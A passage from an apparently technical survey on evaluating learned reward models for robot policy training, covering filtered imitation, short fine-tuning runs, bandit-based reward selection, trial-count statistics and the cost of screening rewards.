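| Imitation: labels and RynnValue | 100% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 82.5% |
| Online: success labels only | 40% | 45% | 40% | 70% | 48.8% |
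| Online: labels and Robometer | 35% | 45% | 65% | 65% | 52.5% |
| Online: labels and RynnValue | 45% | 75% | 70% | 100% | 72.5% |

RynnValue came first on every task with both methods, and the three rewards ranked in the same order by average under both. But Robometer's average lead over plain success labels was 41 points in imitation and only 4 points online. In imitation, Robometer led on all four tasks. Online, it led on one, tied on another, and was one trial behind on each of the other two.

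The mix of attempts in the pool probably explains much of this. Of the 410 recorded attempts, 398 were successes, so success labels could hardly distinguish the recordings, and weighting by them was no better than plain imitation. Progress scores could still identify the better moments within successful attempts. Online training produces more failures, which makes success labels more informative. The imitation test therefore measured Robometer's advantage under conditions that favored progress scores.

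The starting policies also differed. For the drawer and the two-armed transfer, all online runs began from the policy produced by imitation with Robometer, so even the runs that used only success labels benefited from Robometer there. The online trials also varied the objects' starting positions on three tasks, which makes the percentages hard to compare between methods.

Every reward in the table included human success labels. The progress scores were added as κ(γΦ′ − Φ), where Φ and Φ′ are the scores before and after an action and κ is a scale factor. In the online runs, adding such terms doesn't change which policies the reward favors, so bad progress scores could slow learning but couldn't, in principle, make failure the best strategy. The agreement between the two methods is therefore weak evidence about reward models that must identify success without human labels.

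Wu and colleagues compared the two rewards online in a simulator, on different tasks. Starting from 55.6% success, PPO reached 58.9% with LRM's progress scores but ended at 54.4% with Qwen3-VL's. The rewards ranked in the same order in the average real-robot results, but the online difference is small, and each reward had only one training run.

In a third comparison, Robometer was better than RoboReward at choosing segments. Liang and colleagues also found Robometer better with IQL on a mixture of expert and clumsy demonstrations, where RoboReward did no better than a plain success signal. Robometer also did better when the same team trained policies online on a real robot, and in Wu and colleagues' simulator, with 57.4% against 53.4%. But RoboReward did better in *RoboStep*, where policies started from random behavior. Imitation results may therefore better predict how well a reward works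 for fine-tuning a competent policy than for training one from scratch.

In all three studies, the reward that did best in imitation also did best online. But each time, it was the team's own reward model, which had probably received the most tuning. Rewards from outside the team are a better test. One of these, TOPReward, had worked well for weighting demonstrations, but when Wu and colleagues used it for PPO, success fell from 55.6% to 51.1%. The tasks and policies differed between the two uses, but the result shows that a reward can help imitation without helping online training.

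### What a fixed pool hides

Like best-of-N selection, a filter that keeps a fixed top share ignores the reward's scale. Weighted imitation uses the size of reward differences, but researchers often adjust the scale by hand. Huang and colleagues, for example, set κ to 0.1 for RynnValue and to 1.0 for Robometer. This is reasonable for getting the best policy from each reward, but it hides whether the original scale would have worked.

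The pool also limits how much of the training data a reward's mistakes can affect, a limit that reinforcement learning doesn't have. If a behavior makes up a share q of the pool and the filter keeps a share s of the pool, the behavior can make up at most q/s of the kept data. In the earlier toy-and-towel example, the overrated behavior made up 1% of the pool, so it would make up less than 4% of the kept data if the filter kept 26% of the pool.

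A stricter filter makes such an error easier to see. In the toy example, keeping the top 5% would raise the limit to 20%, and keeping the top 1% would raise it to 100%. Comparing policies trained at several strictness levels therefore gives a limited test of exploitation, much like increasing N in best-of-N selection. This comparison requires a large pool of rollouts, since the top 1% of 500 is only five.

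However strict the filter is, the reward model never scores the resulting policy. Imitation errors can take the robot to states that no recording contains, where a learned reward may be unreliable. The evaluation trials already provide rollouts of this policy, labeled for true success. Scoring them with the reward model would take very little extra work and would show whether its false-positive rate has risen since the first audit.

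### When a good reward fails the test

Filtering can also make a good reward look bad. A pool of 60 rollouts from a policy that succeeds 5% of the time contains about three successes. A perfect success detector would keep only those three, and a policy trained on them may just memorize a few movements. In reinforcement learning, the same detector could keep rewarding new successes as the policy improved. If the policy from the true-success control also does badly, the problem is the pool of rollouts.

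Filtering can also make the training data less varied. Suppose half of the rollouts start with the object nearby, where the policy succeeds 80% of the time, and half start with it far away, where the policy succeeds 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 rollouts, a perfect filter keeps 400 with nearby objects and 25 with distant ones. The share with distant objects falls from 50% to 6%, and the new policy may get worse at reaching for them. Keeping an equal number of rollouts from each starting position would avoid this, as long as every position has enough successes.

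Segment filters can remove necessary steps. While a robot lines up a box with a drawer, the image may change little, so the measured progress can be zero or slightly negative even though the movement is essential. This might be why filtering reduced success to zero on the drawer task of Huang and colleagues. RynnValue gave the best results on that task with online training and weighted imitation, so a laboratory that had run only the segment filter would have rejected its best reward for the drawer.

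## When does a short fine-tuning run predict the full one?

In a short fine-tuning run, unlike in reward-filtered behavior cloning, the reward model scores the policy after it has begun to change. The laboratory trains with the settings planned for the full run, stops after perhaps an eighth or a quarter of the budget, and measures how often the new policy actually succeeds. By then the policy has reached states that the initial policy rarely visited, and training has begun to reinforce whatever the reward model scored highly there, including behavior it scored highly by mistake.

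A quarter of one drawer training run is 1,260 rollouts, or about 17 hours of robot time at 48 seconds each. The evaluation takes more rollouts. These can also serve as a fresh audit if people label the types of failure and the reward model scores the rollouts again.

### Speed, final level and decline

Success after a short run depends largely on how fast the policy learns. Success after full training also depends on where learning levels off and on whether overoptimization sets in. Suppose that three rewards train the same policy, which starts at 20% success, and that success after t iterations is

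- reward A: 50 − 30e^(−t/5)
- reward B: 80 − 60e^(−t/20)
- reward C: 20 + 4t − 0.1t²

| Iteration | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 33% | 38% |
| 10 | 46% | 44% | 50% |
| 20 | 49% | 58% | 60% |
| 40 | 50% | 72% | 20% |

The success rate with reward A rises quickly but levels off at 50%, and reward B overtakes A at about iteration 12. Reward C leads at iterations 10 and 20, but its success rate then collapses. The ranking after 40 iterations is the reverse of the ranking after 10.

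Measuring the slope helps a little. Between iterations 5 and 10, success rises by 7 points with A, 10 with B and 12 with C, so A is already slowing down. But C looks better than B on both level and slope, and its early success rates give no sign of the collapse.

### Two sets of robot learning curves

Lee and colleagues used learning curves to decide what kind of score their reward model should give. The earlier finding that policies learn slowly from predicted success or failure comes from these curves, which cover three Robomimic tasks with three seeds each.

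Success rose almost as fast with either the continuous or the five-step progress reward as with the simulator's own success signal. A short run would probably have shown that learning was slowest with the success-or-failure reward, but the two progress rewards gave nearly the same curves even over the full run. The team chose the five-step version because people can label it more consistently.

Liang and colleagues compared three versions of Robometer on two LIBERO tasks. Even a plain success reward eventually brings policies close to 100% success on both tasks, so the comparison doesn't capture differences in final success rate. Any early difference mainly reflects how fast policies learn.

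One version of the reward model learned only to predict progress, from 1,709 successful demonstrations. A second also learned to compare pairs of videos, and a third added 1,929 failed rollouts. The average gap between the final rewards for successes and failures was 0.11 for the first version, 0.22 for the second and 0.46 for the third. Over five seeds, policies learned fastest with the third version, as expected from the earlier argument about flat rewards.

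For a laboratory that can complete the full run, a short run on such tasks would exaggerate the difference between a dense reward and a plain success signal. Training with the dense reward would take less robot time, but the final policies would succeed about equally often.

### Checkpoints from the drawer task

Luo and colleagues evaluated their policies several times during training, which shows what results a shorter run would have given. These runs started from the second drawer policy. Some trained on Robometer and the others on a product reward, which multiplies Robometer's score by the success probability from the small classifier trained on simulator labels. The table gives the average change in percentage points over five runs per reward, each evaluated on the same 512 starting conditions.

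| Iteration | Robometer: success | Robometer: wrong object | Product: success | Product: wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.1 | +0.7 | +3.2 | −0.4 |
| 20 | +3.1 | +2.0 | +8.6 | −0.7 |
| 30 | +6.2 | +2.7 | +12.6 | −1.5 |
| 40 | +8.4 | +3.8 | +15.5 | −0.6 |

The product reward was ahead at every checkpoint, so a short run would have ranked the two correctly on average, but it would have predicted the size of the gain poorly. After a quarter of the budget, Robometer had produced only 13% of its eventual improvement in success, so multiplying the early gain by four would have predicted 4.4 points instead of 8.4.

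Training may start slowly for two reasons. The learning rate began very low and adjusted during the run. Two of the 40 iterations also updated only the network that predicts future rewards, so if those came first, a five-iteration test would include only three updates to the policy.

With Robometer, successes and wrong-object failures both rose from the first checkpoint. A laboratory that tracked only success would have seen steady improvement at all four checkpoints, so finding the harm requires labeling failures by type. Stopping early would not have avoided the harm, because at each checkpoint wrong-object failures had risen by 0.4 to 0.7 points for every point of success gained.

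Even with the right labels, a short run could easily miss the increase, because a rise of 0.7 percentage points is only three or four rollouts out of 512. Even after full training, the confidence interval for the change in wrong-object failures included zero in two of the five runs. The check on the initial policy gave a much clearer warning without any training, because wrong-object failures scored 0.70 on average, compared with 0.34 for all rollouts.

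### Dividing a budget among rewards

Short runs are most useful when a laboratory has several candidate rewards and can't train a policy fully with each. Successive halving trains all of them briefly, drops the worse half, and continues with the rest. With eight rewards and a full run of 40 iterations, it works like this:

| Train until iteration | Rewards still in use | Iterations added for each | Iterations added in all |
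|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 40 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

The total is 100 iterations, compared with 320 for eight full runs. At 126 rollouts per iteration, that is 12,600 rollouts instead of 40,320, or 168 hours of robot time instead of 538.

Each cut should depend on true success and harmful failures, because learned rewards have different scales and a policy that exploits its reward may show the largest gain in score. Measuring these outcomes takes additional rollouts. Halving compares 14 policies before only one reward is left. With 512 rollouts per policy, as in the drawer study, that would take 7,168 rollouts, more than half as many as the training.

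The early cuts are also the least reliable. In the three-reward example, B is last after five iterations but finishes far ahead. In the drawer runs, Robometer had improved success by only 1.1 points after ten iterations, so a cut after five would have depended mostly on chance. A safer plan is to train with all eight rewards to iteration 10, four to iteration 20 and two to iteration 40. This takes 160 iterations, half as many as eight full runs, and leaves a second policy if success collapses in one of the last two runs.

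Halving saves less when full runs are already short. The real-robot runs of Lee and colleagues needed as few as 86 attempts each. Eight such runs, with 20 evaluation trials each, would take 848 attempts. Halving would reduce this to about 515, but it would drop half the rewards after only 11 training attempts each.

### ORSO: returning to a reward that started slowly

Successive halving can't bring back a reward it has dropped. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *ORSO*, avoid this by treating reward selection as a bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who has to divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Here each reward is a machine, and its payout changes as the policy trained on it improves. The algorithm has five steps:

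1. Generate K candidate rewards and start a separate policy for each.
2. Choose one reward with a selection rule.
3. Train its policy for a small part of a full run (1% in the experiments).
4. Measure that policy on the true task reward and update the estimates the rule uses.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then keep the best policy and its reward.

The selection rule with the best results, D3RB, balances the regret (lost true performance) that the candidates accumulate. After t turns, a candidate has the coefficient

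d(t) = max(d_min, (sum of its regrets)/√t),

where d_min is a small positive constant. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total regret of every candidate stays below

6d√(n + 1) + 5c√((n + 1) ln(K ln T/δ)).

Here n is the number of turns the best candidate has had, d is its coefficient after those turns, T is the total number of turns, c is a constant and δ is the permitted probability of failure. If d stays bounded, this limit grows roughly with the square root of n, so the share of the budget that can be wasted training on a poor reward shrinks as n grows.

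The proof assumes that one candidate's total performance is at least as high as every other's after any number of turns, and that its average keeps rising. Rewards A and B break this assumption, because A is ahead at first but B is better in the end. D3RB's original guarantee does not need the assumption, but the guarantee is weaker. It depends on the square of the largest coefficient the best candidate ever had, so a slow start permanently raises the bound.

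Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on six simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to handling objects with a robot hand. GPT-4 wrote the candidate rewards as code. The team compared ORSO with fully training a policy on one reward after another, using 4, 8 or 16 candidates and budgets of 5, 10 or 15 full runs. At the largest budget, ORSO's policies achieved a task reward 56% higher on average. ORSO also matched the policies trained on human-written rewards about as quickly as the full-training method did on up to eight GPUs in parallel.

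Simple rules, such as exploring for a while and then committing to one reward, also did much better than fully training one candidate after another. This suggests that early performance helps predict the final result. But some of the advantage presumably comes from trying more rewards, since a budget of five full runs covers only five of the 16 candidates. In a walking task with 48 or 96 candidates, D3RB consistently found a good reward, while the greedier rules depended more on luck and on average did not beat the human-written reward.

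These savings would be hard to repeat on a real robot. A budget of five full runs means 500 turns, so evaluating the policy in 20 trials after each turn would take 10,000 trials. Labeling the training attempts for true success could replace some of them. The experiments also don't show how well ORSO chooses between video reward models, because the candidate rewards were formulas based on the simulator's measurements.

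### What can make an early result misleading

Random seeds matter more in a short run because the differences between rewards are still small. In the drawer runs above, the product reward led Robometer by 2.1 points at iteration 10 and by 7.1 at iteration 40. Seeds can hide a difference even at the end of a run. In eight runs with each reward from the first drawer policy, success rose by 8.4 to 11.7 points with Robometer and by 11.7 to 17.6 with the simulator's completion reward. The average difference was 4.5 points, but the best Robometer run tied with the worst completion run.

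A short run can make a reward look worse than another when they differ only in scale. In the earlier example of two rewards with the same ranking, the flat one would have failed a short run, even though rescaling its scores would have fixed the problem.

Luo and colleagues reduced such differences by standardizing the training signal and adjusting the learning rate toward a fixed KL divergence per update. Their final policies ended at similar distances from the initial policy, 2.15 nats per decision with Robometer and 2.38 with the product reward. Without such controls, a laboratory can compare policies at the same KL divergence instead of the same iteration. The Robometer policies had improved success by 3.1 points at 1.01 nats, and the product policies by 8.6 points at 1.20 nats.

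The learning rate can change the size and timing of an early gain. A higher rate may improve the policy sooner but also make it collapse earlier. If the full run lowers the rate gradually, the short run should follow the same schedule and stop partway, because compressing the schedule would train a different policy. The training settings may also favor one reward over another. ORSO's experiments used settings that other researchers had tuned for the human-written rewards.

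Late overoptimization is the hardest problem to predict. Success was still rising at iteration 40 in the Robometer runs from the second drawer policy. But Robometer tended to score wrong-object failures above successes both before and after training, so the reweighting formula predicts that success will eventually fall, as it did in some of the selector runs. Even a run that uses the full planned budget may be too short to predict the results of a larger one.

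A very weak initial policy causes the opposite problem, since good and bad rewards can both produce a flat curve. Even if a short run triples the success rate from 1% to 3%, 20 trials will still show no successes 54% of the time. A continuous measure of true progress, such as how far the drawer opened, can reveal changes that don't show up in success counts. In one selector run trained on Robometer, successes fell only from 4 to 3 out of 32, but the average opening of the correct drawer fell from 26% to 11% of the required distance.

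### Short runs in generated video

A simulator avoids the robot time, but building one for a new scene takes work. A learned video simulator, or world model, needs only recordings. *GroundedDream* trained a world model on 80 real rollouts per task. Policies trained inside it succeeded in 51% of real-robot trials on average, up from 31% before training. With an earlier version of the world model, success reached 39%. Several candidate rewards could share the same recordings, so each extra short run would add little robot time.

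World models tend to overestimate weak policies, which makes early-stage policies look too similar. One policy succeeded in 42% of simulator trials, but three world models estimated 58%, 54% and 50%, the last from *GroundedDream*'s improved model. Across checkpoints of the policy π₀ on several tasks, that model's estimates correlated with simulator success at 0.96, versus 0.82 for the earlier version. These correlations combine tasks, so they partly reflect which tasks were easier and may overstate how well the model ranks checkpoints on a single task.

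The same classifier gave the training rewards and judged success in the generated video. That would be circular in a test of rewards, because a policy that exploited the classifier's errors would also appear to succeed. A laboratory comparing rewards this way needs an independent measure of success.

### Choosing checkpoints without new rollouts

A laboratory could also reduce the number of policies it tests on the robot. Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, rank saved versions of a policy by comparing their predicted actions with recordings of successful attempts. At each moment, the method measures the distance δ between the predicted and recorded actions. It divides this by a threshold η, which is larger where the recordings themselves show varied actions in similar situations. The score for that moment is

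w = e^(−max(δ/η − 1, 0)).

Any difference within the threshold scores 1, and a difference of twice the threshold scores 0.37. The method scores movement, rotation and other parts of the action separately, then combines the scores, giving extra weight to the lowest.

RACE multiplies the scores up to each moment and averages these running products, so an early mistake counts more than a late one. For example, an attempt might have ten moments, nine that score 1 and one that scores 0.2. If the mistake comes at the third moment, the result is (2 + 8 × 0.2)/10 = 0.36. If it comes at the ninth, the result is (8 + 2 × 0.2)/10 = 0.84. A plain average would give 0.92 in both cases, even though the early mistake could ruin the rest of the attempt.

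On eight simulated two-armed tasks, RACE's rankings of the 12 checkpoints in each training run had an average Spearman correlation of 0.83 with true success, compared with 0.52 for the usual validation loss. RACE ranked the best checkpoint first in 44% of runs and in the top five in 95%, so testing its top five instead of all 12 would usually find the best one. Kim and colleagues also compared RACE's rankings with 1,800 real-robot trials and found positive correlations for both types of policy they tested.

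All of these policies learned by imitation, and each ranking covered checkpoints from a single training run. A policy trained with reinforcement learning may find a successful movement that is missing from the recordings, and RACE would penalize that movement. The recordings also lack the unusual states that a policy may reach while exploiting a reward. RACE could help choose which checkpoints from a short run to test, but these results don't show that it can rank rewards.

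### The missing comparison of early and final results

None of the robot studies discussed here reports how well early success predicts final success across a set of rewards. The drawer checkpoints come closest, but they cover only two rewards, one of which contains the other.

A laboratory that already plans to train policies fully on many rewards could measure how well short runs predict full ones by saving each policy partway through. In the experiment proposed earlier, with 12 rewards and three seeds, evaluating every policy at iterations 10 and 20, with 100 rollouts each time, would add 7,200 rollouts, or 4% of the training total. The laboratory could then compare the reward rankings at both points with the final one, and check whether adding the slope, the KL divergence or the rate of wrong-object failures improves the prediction.

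## How many trials and how many rewards does a comparison need?

A policy that succeeds in 10 of 20 trials may have a long-run success rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. That range is the Wilson 95% interval, which works well for small samples. For a measured rate p̂ over n trials, it is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Narrowing the interval from ±20 points to ±10 takes about 100 trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, recommends that number for reporting a single success rate. Few laboratories run that many. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) reviewed 13 recent papers on robot policies and found that they typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none gave confidence intervals.

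### Telling two policies apart

Suppose two rewards have each produced one policy, and the policies' true success rates are p₁ and p₂. A standard comparison allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. Its power is the chance of detecting a difference that exists. For 80% power, each policy needs about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials, where p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂.

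| True rates | Trials per policy |
|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 20 |
| 50% and 75% | 58 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 5% and 15% | 141 |

With 20 trials per policy, a laboratory would detect the difference between 50% and 75% only about 37% of the time. Liang and colleagues measured 85% and 55% with two rewards on the bowl task, over 20 trials each, and even that difference gives a p-value of 0.08 in Fisher's exact test. The last row of the table matters for harm, because a laboratory could easily miss a tripling of the wrong-object failure rate from 5% to 15% in a small evaluation.

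These numbers assume independent trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that also gives the figure of 356, warns that trials that share a setup or an operator can be correlated, and correlated trials contain less information than independent ones.

### Shared starting positions and interleaved trials

Some starting positions are harder than others. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting positions. Both policies always succeeded from three of the positions and mostly failed from a fourth. If one policy had happened to start from the easy positions more often, it would have looked much better than the other.

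Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, calculate how much sharing positions helps. If each policy makes J attempts from each of K positions, and the two policies share a fraction s of the positions, the variance of the measured difference is

2[(1 − s)σ² + B/J] / K.

Here σ² is the variance in difficulty between positions, and B is the variance of a single attempt from a fixed position. Sharing all the positions removes the first term if the same positions are hard for both policies.

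Suppose both policies succeed 80% of the time from half of the positions and 20% from the rest, so σ² = 0.09 and B = 0.16. If each policy makes one attempt from each of 20 positions, the standard error of the difference is 16 points if the two policies start from different positions and 13 if they start from the same ones. If each policy instead makes four attempts from each of five positions, and the two policies start from different positions, the standard error is 23 points. For the same number of trials, using more positions therefore gives a smaller standard error than repeating attempts.

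Gläßer and colleagues applied the formula to two robots opening cabinet doors. Sharing half of the arrangements would reduce the smallest difference they could reliably detect from 33.3 to 25.6 percentage points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* gives 57 as the number of matched pairs needed to detect a 20-point difference, assuming the two policies have different outcomes in 30% of pairs. Without matching, distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 70% one takes 93 trials per policy.

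Matching positions doesn't help if the laboratory changes between evaluations. One of the shirt-folding policies succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, then in 0 of 8 from the same positions after people reorganized the lab. Anyone who tested a second policy only after the reorganization would have blamed that policy for the drop. Interleaving the trials avoids this. In *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), the operator runs all the policies in random order from one starting position before moving to the next, which spreads changes in lighting, wear and attention across the policies. Ankile and colleagues also hide which policy is running and reshuffle the labels at every position.

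### Why one trained policy per reward is not enough

Running more trials of one policy gives a better estimate of its success rate, but doesn't show how well another policy trained on the same reward would do. Suppose policies trained on one reward succeed about half the time, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between training runs. The table gives the standard error of the difference in success rate between two such rewards.

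| Training runs per reward | Trials per run | Trials per reward | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 21 points |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 16 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 14 points |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 9 points |

Five runs with 20 trials each give a more precise comparison than one run with 1,000 trials.

The true spread between training runs differs a lot from one experiment to another. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) trained one type of policy four times on the same recordings, changing only the seed. The arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 out of 10 rollouts, although the policies' errors on held-out recordings differed by only about 1%. For another type of policy, the differences between seeds could be due to chance. In *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026), five simulated runs of each of two methods had standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.5 points, and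 the same method did better with every seed. All of these policies learned by imitation. The reinforcement-learning gains on the drawer task varied by 3 to 6 points between runs with the same reward.

Even one saved policy's results can vary more than the formulas assume. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), results for Diffusion Policy, a common type of robot policy, varied three times as much between blocks of trials as they would if the trials were independent.

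A permutation test shows how many runs are enough. It measures how often randomly reassigning the runs to the two rewards would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one. With three runs per reward, there are 20 ways to divide the six runs. Even if every run with one reward beats every run with the other, two of the 20 divisions are as extreme, so the p-value can't go below 0.10. With four runs per reward, it can go as low as 0.03. Luo and colleagues reported p = 0.008 for the extra wrong-object failures after five runs per reward, the lowest value possible with that many runs.

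Their moderately large robot evaluation used three runs per reward and 40 trials per run. The 95% interval for the increase in wrong-object failures with Robometer over completion was about 4 to 25 points. For the difference in success, it was about −13 to +7.5 points. The trials therefore confirmed that Robometer led to more wrong-object failures, but couldn't show which reward had the higher success rate.

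If a robot works without resets, each attempt starts in the state the previous one left, so its result can depend on earlier attempts. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark without resets, recommends treating a whole run as one observation or correcting for this dependence.

### Stopping early without fooling oneself

An ordinary statistical test isn't valid if people decide when to stop after looking at the results, for example by running 20 trials, finding no clear winner and adding 20 more. Checking a 5% test at five evenly spaced points raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that allows a decision after every pair of trials and needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier tests of this kind.

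The same group's later method, which Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Beyond Binary Success*, also accepts graded scores between 0 and 1. It starts with an evidence value X = 1 and updates it after each pair of trials:

X ← X[1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)],

where r₁ and r₀ are the two policies' scores and ξ, between 0 and 1, sets how much is staked on the next pair. If the new policy is no better on average, X isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The laboratory can therefore stop and declare the new policy better as soon as X reaches 20. With ξ = 0.5, this takes eight pairs if the new policy succeeds completely and the old one fails completely every time, or 17 pairs if the new policy always leads by 0.4.

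Five comparisons on real robots would have taken 500 trials at a fixed 50 per policy. The 2025 test needed 376 trials with yes-or-no outcomes, and the newer method needed 286 with partial credit. One comparison remained undecided under both methods.

However, partial credit can hide a difference in success. One of the pancake-flipping policies in the study by Kress-Gazit and colleagues flipped the pancake in all 23 trials but completed the whole task in only 4. A comparison of rewards also must not use partial credit assigned by the reward model being tested.

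### When each reward is one data point

When we check whether a test that avoids full training predicts the results of full training, the sample size is the number of rewards, so thousands of trials on five rewards still give only five data points.

To put an interval around a correlation r across n independent rewards, the usual method transforms it into

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and transforms the ends back. The table shows the result for r = 0.83, the correlation that Lee and colleagues found between a reward model's accuracy and the trained policy's success.

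| Independent rewards | 95% interval for r = 0.83 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.20 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.42 to 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.61 to 0.93 |

With five rewards, even a correlation of 0.83 is compatible with no relationship. Showing that one test without full training predicts better than another is even harder. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that distinguishing two correlations that differ by 0.1 takes about 457 data points. Running both tests on the same rewards should reduce that number, but probably not to as few as a dozen.

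These intervals don't apply to Lee and colleagues' result, because their reward models were all stages of fine-tuning one model and so weren't independent. Almost anything that rises during fine-tuning would correlate with the policies' success, probably even the number of fine-tuning steps, which doesn't help in choosing between two finished models. Repeating the comparison on three tasks doesn't add independent reward models.

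### How weak rewards inflate a correlation

Suppose a test's scores are uncorrelated with final success among eight decent rewards. Adding two very weak rewards, each four standard deviations below the average of the eight on both measures, raises the correlation from 0 to 0.76, but the test still can't help anyone choose among the eight.

Similarly, when Kim and colleagues ranked policy checkpoints, the moderate correlation for one of the measures they compared against RACE came mainly from separating the early checkpoints from the rest. The measure couldn't distinguish the later checkpoints from one another, and those are the ones a laboratory would choose between.

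The effect also works in reverse. If the relation between the test and final success is linear and equally noisy throughout, restricting the rewards to a narrower range changes the correlation to

r′ = ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²),

where u is the spread of test scores in the narrower group divided by the spread in the full one. A correlation of 0.83 falls to 0.60 if the finalists' scores are half as spread out, and to 0.44 if they are a third as spread out. A study should therefore report the correlation among plausible candidates separately.

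Noisy evaluations lower the correlation too. If the policies' true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points and each rate is estimated from 20 trials, each estimate has a sampling error of about 11 points. A true correlation of 0.83 would then be measured as about 0.55.

### The loss from trusting the top choice

A laboratory usually trains on the reward that scores highest in the cheap test, so the success it gives up by doing so is a more practical measure:

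loss = (final success with the best reward) − (final success with the test's top choice).

The top-scoring reward can be a poor choice even when scores correlate strongly with training results. For the language-model rewards in *RewardBench 2*, best-of-16 scores had a correlation of 0.85 with training results, but choosing the reward with the highest score would have lost 6.2 points, nearly all of the possible gain.

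Kim and colleagues report this loss for checkpoints as a share of the gap between the best and worst checkpoints. In simulation, RACE's top choice lost 8% of that gap on average, compared with 24% for the checkpoint chosen by validation loss. Dividing by the gap makes tasks comparable, but very weak candidates can widen the gap and make the result look better. For *RewardBench 2*, the loss would be only 27% of the gap, because a deliberately spoiled reward widens it. The loss in percentage points doesn't have this problem.

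The measured loss is biased upward when each policy gets few trials. Suppose five policies each have a true success rate of 50% and get 20 trials. The highest observed rate will average about 63%, so a test that picks a policy at random will appear to lose about 13 percentage points, although its true loss is zero. Running new trials of the apparent best policy and the test's choice removes most of this bias. One set of rewards also gives only one value of the loss, so a study should repeat the calculation on other sets, or at least on random subsets of the candidates.

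### What each test costs

The table shows what one reward requires on a robot. Figures marked "est." are estimates, and the estimated times assume 48 seconds per rollout, without resets.

| Test | Rollouts | Human labels | Policy training | Robot time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline accuracy | no new ones | no new ones | none | none |
| Success-detector audit | 100 | 100 | none | 1.3 hours (est.) |
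| Check on the initial policy | 120–512 | 120–512 (est.) | none | 1.6–6.8 hours (est.) |
| Best-of-N selection | 320 (est.) | 320 (est.) | none | 4.3 hours (est.) |
| Reward-filtered behavior cloning | 60 to train, 60 to evaluate | 60 (est.) | one imitation run | 1.6 hours (est.) |
| Short fine-tuning run | 1,260 to train, 100 to evaluate (est.) | 100 (est.) | a quarter of a full run | 18 hours (est.) |
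| Full training, simulated drawer task | 5,040 to train, 512 to evaluate | none, the simulator labels | one full run | 74 hours if done on a robot (est.) |
| Full training, real bowl task | 10,000 steps to train, 20 trials to evaluate | 20 (est.) | one full run | at most 45 minutes, plus 16 minutes to evaluate (est.) |

The audit figure is the size of the failure-detection set that Liang and colleagues used, which covered seven tasks. The behavior-cloning figures come from Wu and colleagues and leave out the control policies. Luo and colleagues suggest that, without a simulator, a person could label the initial policy's rollouts by watching the videos.

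One of the two full training runs took about 70 times as much robot time as the other. On the bowl task, full training took less time than most of the tests meant to replace it. However, tests that use only the initial policy's rollouts can reuse them for every candidate reward, while full training needs a separate run for each.

Resets and supervision can take much longer than the rollouts. One person needed three days to run about 150 trials on one of the robots used by Gläßer and colleagues. At that pace, 512 rollouts would take about ten days. An automated station described in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* ran about 850 attempts in 24 hours, so 5,040 would take about six days.

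### When screening pays

Suppose a laboratory tries candidate rewards one at a time until it finds a good one. A share q of the candidates is bad. The cheap test costs c, and full training with evaluation costs C. The test rejects a share d of the bad rewards and a share f of the good ones.

Without the test, the expected cost of finding a good reward is C/(1 − q). With it, the expected cost is

C + [c + Cq(1 − d)] / [(1 − q)(1 − f)].

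Comparing the two shows that the test saves money when

c < q(d − f)C.

For the simulated drawer task, a 512-rollout check uses about 9% as many rollouts as full training with evaluation. If half of the candidates are bad, and the check rejects 80% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones, then q(d − f) = 0.3. The check is worthwhile because 0.3 is greater than 0.09. It reduces the expected number of rollouts from about 11,100 to 8,200.

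On the real bowl task, a check with 120 rollouts would take 96 minutes, compared with about 61 for full training and evaluation, so it could not satisfy the inequality. If five rewards shared the rollouts, the check would take 19 minutes per reward, which is roughly the break-even point.

Training on a bad reward may also break parts or require someone to step in. If such damage and interventions add an average cost H per bad reward, the condition becomes c < q(d − f)(C + H), so a check can be worthwhile even when training is quick.

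The formula assumes that another good candidate will be available if the test rejects one. If only one of five available rewards is good, the test has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it. A laboratory in that position should use the test to decide which reward to train on first and keep the others in reserve. Successive halving also risks rejecting the only good reward each time it cuts candidates.

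The detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f are the hardest numbers to find. The check by Luo and colleagues was correct in all nine studies, flagging five and not the other four. Even if the nine were independent, the 95% intervals would allow d to be as low as 48% and f as high as 60%. At those extremes, d − f would be negative, and screening would lose money however little it cost.
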